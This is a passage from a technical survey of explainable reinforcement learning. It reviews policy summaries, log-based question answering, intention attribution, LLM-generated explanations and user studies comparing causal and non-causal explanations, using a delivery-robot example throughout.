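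They therefore show only the most probable path from the start to the goal. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Giving each step a length of −log(probability) turns this product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable path. The system keeps only the moments on that path when robots complete a task and draws them as a chart with a row for each robot. In the example, the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the flying robot puts out a fire.

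Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people, who also saw animations of the most probable path. On average, participants answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. But the questions favoured the charts. One asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle, which a reader can look up in the chart but has to spot in the animation. Participants rated the charts as more complete, but their other ratings did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move.

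The most probable path may still have a low probability. The path in the example has eight states, so if each of its seven steps had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow that exact path in only about 21% of runs, though other paths might complete the tasks in the same order.

The chart also assumes that one policy controls the whole team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), each agent has its own policy, sees only its surroundings, and acts without a shared clock, so the order of two tasks may be unknown. The paper's method uses a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from one task to another only if the first must come before the second. For example, suppose robot 1 does A and then C, robot 2 does B, C and then D, and the two robots do C together. The diagram has arrows from A to C, from B to C and from C to D, but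 none between A and B, because the robots' logs don't record which came first. If a third robot helped with A and then D, its sequence would add an arrow from A to D, but the algorithm would remove that arrow because the path through C already gives the order.

These diagrams are compact, but each covers only one run. For nine robots with seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, while separate policy graphs for the robots had 534 in total. The policy graphs covered 100 runs, however, and each of those runs produced a different diagram. A fairer comparison would count the nodes in all the diagrams a user needs to see to understand the team.

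In the user study, 20 people used either the new summaries or policy graphs displayed side by side to answer questions about which agents could do a task, which agent was most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. The summaries showed the three most frequent plans as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs, and took about the same time with both.

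Participants nevertheless showed only a limited preference for the new summaries. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher, even though participants already knew how many questions they had answered correctly when they gave their ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants were more familiar with the flowchart layout of the policy graphs. With 20 participants, the study could also have missed modest differences. But the 2022 study found the same pattern with 116 participants, so people may not notice, or not much care, that one summary helps them answer more questions.

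### What the manager still cannot tell

Septon and colleagues note that an explanation of one decision gives no information about what an agent does in other contexts. The manager might learn from a summary that the robot always charges before a long trip, that it sometimes circles between two corridors without delivering anything, or that two robots have to cooperate to move a heavy parcel. She could learn this without knowing what to ask.

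Someone who watches a summary of an agent's behaviour may not learn how often the moments it shows happen. HIGHLIGHTS is designed to favour important moments over common ones, and Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give too much weight to what they happen to see. Comparing two agents is also difficult if each has its own summary. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the most important states. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer cannot tell what one agent would have done in the other's place.

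The clips also do not explain the robot's choices. HIGHLIGHTS compares the values of different actions to choose a clip, but the viewer sees only the action the robot took. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes later systems that add explanations of individual decisions to the clips. A graph gives conditions for each action, but these depend on the features someone chose to record. For example, if the features include the time of day but not whether the door at the junction is closed, the graph will link the robot's left turns to the evening, even if the robot is responding to the closed door.

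## How are people's questions about an agent answered without a causal model?

After reading a summary, the building manager may still have a question, such as why the robot so often turns left at the junction. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented a system that answers such questions from a record of the robot's behaviour. Because the system relies on observed behaviour, it works for robots that run on hand-written rules or neural networks. Later systems extend the idea to goals, teams and freer language.

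### From a log to a sentence

The method has five steps:

1. Record the robot's states and actions while it works.
2. Describe each state with *predicates*, statements that are either true or false, such as "the battery is low". People choose these in advance.
3. Match the question to one of three templates: "When do you do X?", "Why didn't you do X?" or "What will you do when Y?"
4. Sort the recorded states into those that fit the question and those that don't.
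5. Find the shortest logical phrase that is true of every state that fits and false of every state that doesn't, and put it into a ready-made sentence.

The last step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains eight different states at the junction, where the charger is to the left.

| State | Door on right closed | Evening | Battery low | Carrying parcel | Turn |
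|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Left |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Left |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Left |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Left |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | No | Left |
| 7 | No | No | No | Yes | Right |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | Right |

The manager asks, "When do you turn left?" States 1 to 6 fit the question, and states 7 and 8 do not. States 1 and 2 differ only in the parcel, so the algorithm merges them and drops the parcel from the description. It does the same with states 3 and 4, then merges the two results and drops the battery, which leaves "the door is closed and it is evening".

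The algorithm can shorten this further. The caretaker closes the door every evening, so the log contains no closed door in the daytime and no open door in the evening. Those combinations belong to neither group, so the description can cover them or not. "The door is closed" covers states 1 to 4 and is false of states 7 and 8, and "the battery is low" covers states 3 to 6, so the reply is "I turn left when the door on the right is closed or when my battery is low."

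"When it is evening or when my battery is low" would fit the log equally well and be just as short, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

When asked "What will you do when your battery is low?", the system looks up states 3 to 6 and replies that the robot turns left. Hayes and Shah suggest that such replies can help non-experts diagnose faults. For example, a caretaker who knew that somebody had moved the charger to the right-hand corridor last week could tell from the reply that the robot had not adapted.

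### What "why didn't you?" compares

Now the manager asks about state 1, "Why didn't you turn right?" The system looks for the shortest phrase that is true of state 1 and false of every state where the robot did turn right. "The door is closed" meets this condition, so the reply is "I didn't turn right because the door on the right was closed."

The word "because" comes from the sentence template. The system has found only a difference between two sets of recorded states, and "it was evening" is also such a difference. Nobody has opened the door to test whether the robot would then turn right.

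The reply can mislead even when every predicate in the log affects the robot. In state 3 the door is closed and the battery is low, and either fact alone distinguishes it from states 7 and 8. If the system happens to pick the battery, the manager may charge it and find that the robot still turns left because the door is still closed.

If somebody closed the door at noon while the battery was full, we could tell from the log whether the door or the evening affects the agent's behaviour. The method can use the result of such an experiment, but it has no step for suggesting one, and it produces answers with the same confidence when that result is missing.

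### Adding the agent's aims

These replies cite only what was true when the robot acted. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) object that such replies leave out long-term behaviour and the agent's goals. Their follow-up, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), gives the example of a chef who puts a pot on the hob. Asked why, the chef would talk about making pasta carbonara, not say that the pot was full of water or that the hob was free.

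To answer in these terms, the system builds a policy graph from the log, as Montese does for the self-driving car. The user then proposes a *desire*, which consists of an action and the states in which taking it would fulfil the desire. For the delivery robot, one desire might be to dock at the charger when the battery is low. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s, written I_d(s), is again the probability that it will do so. In states where the agent cannot yet fulfil the desire,

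I_d(s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) I_d(s′), summed over actions a and next states s′.

The algorithm works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire, and stops when the remaining contributions are very small.

Suppose that at the junction, with a low battery, the robot turns left 80% of the time and reaches the charger, where it docks 90% of the time. If it never returns after missing either chance, its intention to charge is 0.9 at the charger and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at the junction. The manager can ask three questions:

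- **"What do you intend to do?"** The system lists every desire whose intention reaches a *commitment threshold* that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot at the junction intends to charge. With a threshold of 0.8, the system attributes no intention to it.
- **"Why do you turn left?"** The system checks whether the action raises any of these intentions. Turning left raises the intention to charge from 0.72 to 0.9, so the answer is that it helps the robot to charge.
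- **"How do you plan to do it?"** The system traces a path through the graph to the point where the robot docks.

A low threshold lets the system explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of its explanations will refer to things that never happen. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off, using the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention and the average probability that it fulfils an intention once attributed.

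The method was tested on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, using graphs built from 1,500 games. In one state, an agent is holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. Its intention to serve is 0.505, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system reports that it intends to serve. The plan is to scoop up the soup, move right, move down and hand it over, and the intention rises to 0.82, 0.89 and then 1 along the way. However, this is the most favourable path, and the system's answer to "why?" is that interacting with the pot raises the intention by only 0.08.

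The agent's intention to serve is low because its partner is standing near the dishes and may be fetching one. About half the time, the agent gives up and lets the partner serve. A user told only "I intend to serve" would wrongly expect the agent to serve in nearly half of these cases, so the system should also report the probability.

The answer to "why?" also doesn't show that an intention caused the action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reason that if an intention caused an action, the action must raise the intention, but an action can also raise an intention that didn't cause it. If a robot turns left only because the door is closed, and the turn also brings it closer to the charger, the system's answer would be that the robot turned left to charge.

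They accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but argue that people do it constantly and find it useful. Their graph makes the attribution testable, since anyone can count how often the robot goes on to charge. This is a good defence of the number as a prediction, but it does not show why the robot turned.

The method also cannot explain actions that the agent never took during recording. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest letting the system try such actions in the environment. This would show what happens after a right turn, but not what makes the robot turn left, because the experimenter would be choosing the action. They have not tested the explanations on people.

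### Questions about a team

When several agents work together, their combined predicates quickly become too many to handle. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method to their three rescue robots and asked when the flying robot rescues the victim. The answer was that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This leaves out the most important fact, that a rescue requires a flying robot and a ground robot to work together.

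The system filters the log using knowledge of the task. For a question about rescues, it keeps only the predicates about the victim and counts a state as fitting only if a flying robot and a ground robot can both take part. The reply then takes the form "Robot III rescues the victim when it and robot I both detect the victim, or when it and robot II both do."

Filtering also greatly reduces computation. The published bound on the algorithm's running time is 3ⁿ / ln n for n predicates. Three robots with six predicates each have 18 in total, which gives a bound of about 134 million. Keeping two predicates per robot reduces the bound to about 400. In practice, the unfiltered method failed to answer a "when" question about four rescue robots within an hour, while the filtered method took 31 milliseconds.

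In a study, 116 people answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust. The published sample questions for "when" and "why not" are yes/no, and those for "what" offer five actions to choose from. If all the questions took this form, guessing would give about 2.4 correct answers, so the unfiltered explanations may not have helped.

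But the filter includes the need for cooperation in the explanation because people specified it beforehand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants learning the rules of the task rather than the robots' policy. The filter could also hide a fault. If the robots had learned a pointless habit of rescuing victims only when no fire was in sight, the filtered explanation would not mention it.

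In their later work on robots with separate policies, Boggess and colleagues handled logs that do not always record which task came first. Suppose someone asks when agents 2 and 4 do task C. If task A always comes before C, the system answers that A must be complete. If the logs do not show whether B comes before C, it answers that B *may* need to be complete. The system treats an uncertain predicate as true when it simplifies the formula, so that it does not omit a possible requirement.

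For comparison, applying Hayes and Shah's method to each of nine rescue robots separately and combining the replies gave 54 conditions for a "when" question. The new method gave 9 certain conditions and 2 possible ones. It did less well in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks. The robots' timing there was so loosely connected that the method found no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, which is too many to use.

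Both kinds of explanation were tested on 21 people, using a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three types of question. The average improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of the improvements, which is a very large effect. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, whereas the same paper's summaries had scored higher only for completeness. However, the comparison method could not express a possible condition, so it was at a disadvantage on questions about what might happen.

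### Letting a language model write the answer

Templates produce stiff sentences and allow only a few kinds of question. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, use a language model instead. As in the distal explanation model, a decision tree imitates the agent, and the system lists the conditions on the tree's path to an action. The language model receives this list, a description of the environment and a few examples, and writes an explanation in ordinary prose.

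The training method, DAgger, also collects states that the tree reaches when it acts by itself, and labels each one with the action the agent would take there. In practice, this requires querying the agent, so a log of its past behaviour may not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated building of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed one of three strategies: dealing with rubble and victims immediately, exploring every room first, or ignoring both and walking a fixed route. The table shows how often the explanation identified the strategy. For the first two strategies, it covers only situations where both would have led to the same action.

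| What the language model received | Act at once | Explore first | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Examples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the current situation | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, the language model answered as if the agents would act at once, which is the sensible thing to do. It therefore did fairly well with sensible agents but failed almost completely with the others. The figures for the first two strategies come from only 20 explanations each, but the gap for exploring agents is too large to be due to chance.

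The path was less useful for predicting what an agent would do next. When an agent that acts at once was about to reach its goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the examples. The path contains only the conditions behind the present action, which may have little to do with the next one.

In a study with 40 people and 1,106 comparisons, participants preferred explanations based on the path to those based on examples and to a literal, template-based translation of the same path. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. About half of the example-based explanations contained a false statement or faulty reasoning, but this made no significant difference to people's preferences. Participants either did not notice the errors or did not mind them, so their preference for the path-based explanations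 is not evidence that those explanations are accurate. A separate check by hand is better evidence of accuracy, as it found such errors in at most 15% of the path-based explanations.

Ten other people had five minutes to ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it acted immediately. Many asked what the agent would have done if something had been different. The path through the tree is a poor basis for answering this, because changing a feature the tree never checked cannot alter the tree's action, and changing one it did check may lead to a branch the language model has not seen. Running the tree on the changed situation would give a reliable answer about the tree, though not necessarily about the agent. In AXIS, by contrast, the language model can test such a change in a simulator.

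*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) continues this work with the same three steps, and again reports far fewer false statements when the language model is given a path. In 2025, Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the language model, training it further for the task. Newer language models may make fewer errors than those of 2023, as Zhang and colleagues expected, but even a better model cannot recover conditions that the tree has left out.

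### Who chooses the predicates

All of these methods depend on how people describe the agent's situation. In the junction log, if nobody had recorded the battery, states 5 and 7 would have the same description, and so would states 6 and 8, although the robot turned left in one of each pair and right in the other. In the version by Boggess and colleagues, a state fits a "when" question if the agent ever took the action there. Every state would then fit "turn left", and the method would produce the false answer that the robot always turns left at the junction.

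A manager who has seen the robot turn right would notice that this is wrong. If the missing predicate were the door, the reply would mention the evening instead, and the log would contain no evidence against it.

Boggess and colleagues let the user choose the predicates, and say that these must include enough information for the explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues discuss a method by Liu and colleagues that chooses them automatically with a decision tree, but object that the resulting predicates may themselves need explaining. For example, "sugar high" is not much help if the program picked an arbitrary cut-off. Zhang and colleagues also use a tree whose conditions are selected automatically, but its inputs must already mean something to people. They acknowledge that it does not work for dense inputs such as images, and suggest first extracting recognisable concepts from them.

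In their 2024 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user revise the choice of predicates. The user proposes a set, builds the graph, and checks how often the system can attribute an intention and how often the agent fulfils it. If the scores are poor, the user changes the predicates or looks for new desires in the parts of the graph that have no attributed intention. The user would probably notice that the battery was missing from the predicates, because the robot would seem to head for the charger at random. But a missing door would go unnoticed as long as the caretaker keeps to his schedule, because a graph with the evening in place of the door predicts the robot's behaviour equally well and gets the same scores.

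## Do users do better with causal explanations than with non-causal ones?

A pattern in a log can predict an agent's behaviour well, so people may not gain anything from the extra work of producing a causal explanation. In tests with people, researchers have mostly found that causal explanations help more than no explanation, and that people prefer them to explanations that cite a single factor. But these causal explanations also tended to be longer or to mention the agent's goal, so the gains may have little to do with causality.

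### Predicting a StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three of the groups could ask any number of "why" and "why not" questions after each clip. One of these received answers from the action influence model, and another received answers from a more detailed version of the model, whose graph also included the game's low-level actions. The third received answers of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". The fourth group saw only the clips.

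Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, which makes the scores in the bottom two rows look very poor. But hardly anyone chose that answer, and when Madumal and colleagues repeated their analysis without giving credit for it, the means barely changed. The last column comes from that second analysis.

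People with causal explanations scored about 2.4 points more than people with none (p = 0.006) and about 2 points more than people with relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Madumal and colleagues swap these two p-values in their text, but their table is correct. The gain over relevant-variable explanations is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8 points). People with detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than either comparison group, although their explanations contained the same kind of causal information.

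The relevant-variable explanations are also an odd example of a non-causal method, because saying what an action is likely to increase is a claim about its effect. They leave out the rest of the chain, from that effect to the agent's goal, and any comparison with the action the user asked about. The people given causal explanations had all of this, as well as a picture of the relevant part of the graph. The experiment is fairly good evidence that it helps to know what an action is for, but it cannot show that a causal model is the only or best way to tell people.

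People also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Causal explanations scored higher than relevant-variable ones for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (by 1.01) and satisfaction (by 0.74). The difference in how well people felt they understood was 0.40 and not significant. Compared with no explanation, causal explanations were significantly better only for sufficient detail. These differences imply that relevant-variable explanations were rated slightly lower than no explanation on all four items, so they were a weak baseline.

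Trust did not change significantly on any of its four items, which covered confidence, predictability, reliability and safety. The abstract can give a different impression, because Madumal and colleagues list trust among their measures there and then write that causal explanations "perform better on these measures". In the body of the paper, they suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player.

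### Adding the agent's next step

The same researchers ran a second experiment for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, with 90 people and three scenarios. One was the fighting game from the first experiment. In another, the agent had to find a missing unit and fly it back to base. In the third, the agent and the participant each controlled part of the map and had to put up a series of buildings together. Each participant received no explanation in one scenario, a causal explanation in another, and a distal explanation in the third. A distal explanation also names the later action that the present one makes possible.

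Participants then made four predictions per scenario. In the shared building task, they chose their own next action instead, and the right answer was the one that best supported the agent.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared building | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Ordinary causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only on one of the researchers' two statistical tests. That test treats all 120 predictions in a group as independent, although each person made four of them. The other test compares people's scores and gives p = 0.056. But the gain was 15 percentage points, the same as in the first experiment (68% correct with causal explanations, 53% with none), so causal explanations seem to help with this particular game. In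 the other two scenarios, the gains were 9 and 4 points, which could easily be chance.

Distal explanations worked better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than ordinary causal explanations only in the shared building task, by 31 points. That task required putting up structures in the right order, so people who had read which action each step makes possible had learned almost exactly what the test required. The distal explanations also used a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy, and the ordinary causal ones did not, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the tree from the benefit of naming the next action.

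Ratings followed the same pattern. In the shared task, distal explanations received the top mark about 40% of the time on each of four qualities, compared with about 20% for ordinary causal explanations. In the other two scenarios, only one of the eight differences was significant. Participants saw no non-causal explanations, so the experiment helps in choosing between causal methods but not in deciding whether to use one.

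### Ranking explanations of a lane change

Nashed and Goldman compared causal and non-causal methods. They showed 189 people from the United States and Canada three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After an action such as a lane change, people ranked seven explanations of it from best to worst. Four came from the researchers' causal method, one for each part of the decision process that it can use in an explanation. The other three came from older methods not based on a definition of cause. All seven began with "The car did this because", followed by one or more reasons.

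| Place | Method | What it cites | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint 1st | Nashed and Goldman | State factors | Yes |
| Joint 1st | Nashed and Goldman | Future values | Yes |
| 3rd | Elizalde and colleagues | State factors | No |
| Joint 4th | Nashed and Goldman | Rewards | Yes |
| Joint 4th | Nashed and Goldman | Transition probabilities | Yes |
| 6th | Khan and colleagues | Rewards | No |
| 7th | Wang and colleagues | Transition probabilities | No |

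People preferred causal explanations to non-causal ones of the same type for state factors, rewards and transition probabilities. There was no non-causal explanation based on future values to compare with the causal one. The preferences were the same for men and women, across age groups, and for people who drove often or rarely.

However, what an explanation cited mattered at least as much as whether it was causal. The non-causal method of Elizalde and colleagues beat two of the four causal explanations. It cites facts about the road that a passenger can see, such as which lane the car is in. Rewards and transition probabilities are quantities in the planner's calculations, and identifying their causal role does not make them more familiar. The method based on likelihoods came last, which fits Miller's finding that people are rarely satisfied with statistics.

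Nashed and Goldman also ranked the four types of information and put state factors ahead of future values. When a type had two explanations, they counted only the one each participant liked better. This gave state factors, which had two explanations, an advantage over future values, which had one, so the result is weaker than it looks. In the ranking of individual methods, the causal explanations of these two types tied.

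### Did the causal explanations win by saying more?

Nashed and Goldman print one pair of explanations in full. In the non-causal one, the car moved to the right lane because it was in the left lane. The causal one gives the same reason and adds that the estimated time to a collision in the left lane was two seconds and that the right lane was empty. They think people preferred the causal explanations because these were consistently relevant. That is true of this pair, since being in the left lane barely explains why the car left it. But the causal explanation also gives three reasons instead of one, so people may have preferred it because it was longer.

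Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Zemla and colleagues of explanations from sources such as Wikipedia and the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Readers gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and contained more causes. In experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, people preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant.

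Blom and colleagues directly tested what happens when a system leaves causes out. Their system explains the conclusions of a rule-based program, for example that a vessel is fishing illegally or that there will be fog. It can shorten an explanation by removing repeated facts, background knowledge, or the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion. They analysed ratings from 111 people, who saw a shorter and a longer explanation of the same conclusion side by side. In 10 of 18 pairs, people rated the longer explanation significantly higher on all five questions, including whether it was satisfying and trustworthy. The significance threshold was a lenient 0.1.

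However, the longest explanations, from which the system had removed nothing, did no better than those without the repetition, and 65% of participants said that the longer version contained no additional information. Participants were also unimpressed when an explanation of a heatwave prediction added that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25. They valued the general rules, because these showed why the facts led to the conclusion. Five people with a defence background took part separately, and one pointed out that the program's definition of "illegal fishing activities" need not involve any fish. Without the rule containing that definition, the program's conclusion would have made little sense.

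Blom and colleagues conclude that people care about coherence, or how well the causes in an explanation fit together. This is a plausible reading of the ratings and comments, but the study did not separate coherence from length. All the explanations in the study were causal and concerned weather and shipping rather than an agent's choices.

If the same holds for driving, the explanation with three reasons probably did well because the reasons combine. If a car is two seconds from a collision and the lane beside it is empty, it has an obvious reason to move over, but neither fact explains much by itself. A causal method has an advantage here if it reliably finds such combinations, and the one Nashed and Goldman use can test several factors together. Researchers could test whether people value this by repeating the ranking with non-causal explanations that also contain three reasons.

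Even then, the ranking would not show whether people can recognise a real cause, because participants could not check any of the explanations. They also never had to predict anything, so nobody knows whether the explanations they liked best would have helped them understand the car.

### Comparison with human explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA, their system that finds causes by simulating traffic, with a more demanding baseline: explanations written by people. They asked 54 people to watch animations of a self-driving car in four scenarios and explain its behaviour in their own words. They collected 408 explanations and discarded 26 that were empty, and other people rated the rest for quality. For each scenario, the researchers then mixed the 25 best human explanations with five from CEMA, and 200 new participants each rated a random ten from the mixture on a five-point scale.

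Ratings averaged about 3.3. The human explanations scored 0.16 lower than CEMA's, but the difference was not significant. Half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold. Among the other half, the gap was 0.22 and significant. It is impressive that explanations from a rule-based text generator were rated as highly as the best-rated human ones, although the people who wrote those had only watched an animation and had no access to the car's planner. Gyevnar and colleagues also considered a comparison with ChatGPT but found its answers inconsistent and only sometimes correct.

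The study shows that the causes CEMA gives sound about as good as those given by ordinary observers, who also cite causes and goals when they explain why a car changed lanes. It doesn't test whether CEMA's explanations would sound better than a non-causal one, such as "the car usually changes lanes when the one in front slows down".

Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust by giving half of the participants a questionnaire before they rated the explanations and the other half the same questionnaire afterwards. Trust in self-driving cars was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant rise, though it remained low. The rise cannot be attributed to CEMA alone, because participants read its explanations mixed with human ones, and the pool contained five times as many human explanations.

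Gyevnar and colleagues cite another result in CEMA's favour. Participants who rated its explanations higher also trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of human explanations showed no such link. But trust could instead have affected the ratings, because people who already trust these cars may be more willing to accept the reasons the cars give. Researchers could settle this by showing some participants only CEMA's explanations and others only human ones.

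Several participants commented that they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, even if this made it slower. In one scenario, CEMA's explanation for not stopping to give way is that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. This may be accurate and still make a nervous passenger trust the car less. Her loss of trust would show that the explanation had worked, because she would have learned that the car accepts more risk than she does.

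### The kind of "why" that people ask

So far, causal explanations have come out ahead or level. In a study with a household robot, people chose a different kind of explanation when they had a different question. Daruna, Das and Chernova (2022), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding*, showed people videos of a simulated robot that was cleaning a home. They interrupted the robot after one action and presented a question, along with possible replies. Each participant saw one of two questions about each of 15 situations:

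- **A question about the action**, such as "Why will you move to the sink?"
- **A question about a belief**, such as "Why do you think you will find a washing sponge in a sink?"

Some replies were "causal-link-based", such as that the robot will move from the table to the sink so it can later grab the scrubber. Others came from a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts about household objects. One was roughly that a cleaning rag is often in a cabinet, a cabinet can contain a towel, and a towel is used to wipe, so a cleaning rag may be used to wipe.

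People tended to choose the plan-based reply to questions about actions and the knowledge-based reply to questions about beliefs. The type of question had a significant effect on their choice in 11 of the 15 situations. Only 33 of the 50 recruits passed the attention checks, so each question about each situation had around 16 answers, and the researchers could easily have missed an effect in the other four situations.

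"Causal" has a narrower meaning in this study than in the StarCraft and driving experiments. A planner represents each action by what it requires and what it brings about. Grabbing the scrubber requires being at the sink, and moving to the sink brings that about, so the planner links the two steps. A reply built from such links gives a step's purpose within the plan, but it does not compare the step with an alternative or show what would have made the robot choose differently. If there were another scrubber in the cupboard, the reply would not explain why the robot went to the sink instead.

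The result was partly predictable. "To later grab the sponge" doesn't answer the question of why the robot expects a sponge in the sink, so people had little choice but to pick the other reply, however clumsy. The other experiments also used questions suited to causal methods. Nashed and Goldman asked people to rank explanations of why a car had acted, and Madumal and colleagues let them ask only "why" and "why not" about actions. A building manager who wants to know when the robot turns left, or where it thinks the parcels are, might rank the explanations quite differently.

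Daruna and colleagues also tested whether people could use the knowledge-based explanations to repair a robot. They corrupted 30% of the facts in its knowledge, for example by storing the claim that sponges are used for microwaving. They then showed 18 people explanations based on these facts and asked them to replace any that were false. When three people voted on each answer, 86.6% of the corrections were right. The researchers then corrected 86.6% of the corrupted facts and retrained the robot's model. The model's score for inferring missing facts rose from 32.1% to 69.9%, and the robot's task success rate improved by about a third.

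This optimistically assumes that people would eventually come across every false fact and correct them all equally well. The study also didn't include a causal method for comparison. But the repair task tests usefulness better than asking people what they prefer, and it shows that people can use an explanation to find a fault even if it doesn't say what caused an action. Here the explanations listed facts that the robot treated as true, so correcting one changed something the robot relied on.

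### Where a causal explanation ought to help most

None of these experiments compared a causal method with a policy summary such as HIGHLIGHTS, or with a system that answers questions from a log. Their non-causal explanations were mostly sentences that gave one reason, and some were so weak that people liked them no better than no explanation. Researchers who develop non-causal methods have used similar baselines. Amir and Amir compared their clips with random clips, and Boggess and colleagues compared filtered replies with unfiltered ones. Scores from separate studies cannot replace a direct comparison, because predicting a StarCraft agent's next action is a different task from picking the better of two Pac-Man players.

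A direct comparison would probably need more people. With 30 participants per group, Madumal and colleagues could only detect differences of about 1.9 points or more on a 16-point scale. A good non-causal explanation would presumably score closer to the causal one than their baselines did. To detect a one-point difference with the same analysis, they would have needed just over 100 people per group.

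It would also need different questions. In half of the clips in their prediction test, the agent did something participants had not seen during training but could work out by combining earlier explanations. Participants did slightly worse on these clips. No other prediction task in these studies was so clearly designed to test predictions in unfamiliar situations, but the agent was still playing the same game in its usual way.

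People who know the cause of an agent's behaviour should predict it better when something breaks the usual pattern. Suppose an experimenter tells one group that the delivery robot turns left in the evening, and another that it turns left when the door on the right is closed. Both groups will correctly predict what it does on ordinary evenings. The experimenter then tells them that the caretaker is ill, the battery is full and the door will stay open tonight, and asks which way the robot will turn. The first group should answer left and the second right, and the experimenter can run the robot to see which explanation led to the correct prediction.

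## How much do contrast, overview and stated purpose help on their own?

Causal explanations usually contain more than a cause. Those that did well in the StarCraft and driving studies also included a comparison, a goal or extra reasons, and any of these could account for the better predictions and higher ratings. Other researchers have tested explanations that contain some of these elements without a causal model, and their results roughly indicate how much each one contributes.

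### Splitting an agent's expectations by reward

Two of the research teams used reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as a method of explanation in 2019. An ordinary agent learns a single value Q(s, a) for each action, which mixes together everything it expects to gain or lose. If the reward has several parts, the agent can instead learn a separate value for each part c and choose the action with the highest total:

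Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the types of reward c.

In a neural network, the types of reward share the lower layers and each has its own output. The explanation is a bar chart of the value for each type.

Suppose that the delivery robot at the junction expects the following (the numbers are invented).

| Action | Delivery | Collisions | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 7.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 6.1 |
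| Turn right | 8.1 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 4.6 |

Delivery and energy both favour turning right, so the robot turns left only because it expects fewer collisions there. The robot chooses by adding up these numbers, so deleting the collision column would make it turn right (7.6 against 6.3). In this respect, reward decomposition is closer to a causal explanation than Nashed and colleagues' "No" suggests. But it doesn't identify what makes the robot expect more collisions on the right, such as a crowded corridor.

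The bars show what the agent is trying to achieve. They provide a contrast only if the user also sees the bars for the other action.

### Watching the action not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows where an alternative action would have led. COViz runs the agent in a simulator and saves the current state. It forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps, and records the result. It then restores the saved state and lets the agent take its preferred action. The experiments used a highway game, in which one video shows both futures. The agent's car is green, and a red rectangle starting from the same place follows the alternative path.

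The system does this for every state the agent passes through, so it needs a way to choose which ones to show. It scores a state s by how differently the two futures turn out:

Im(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|,

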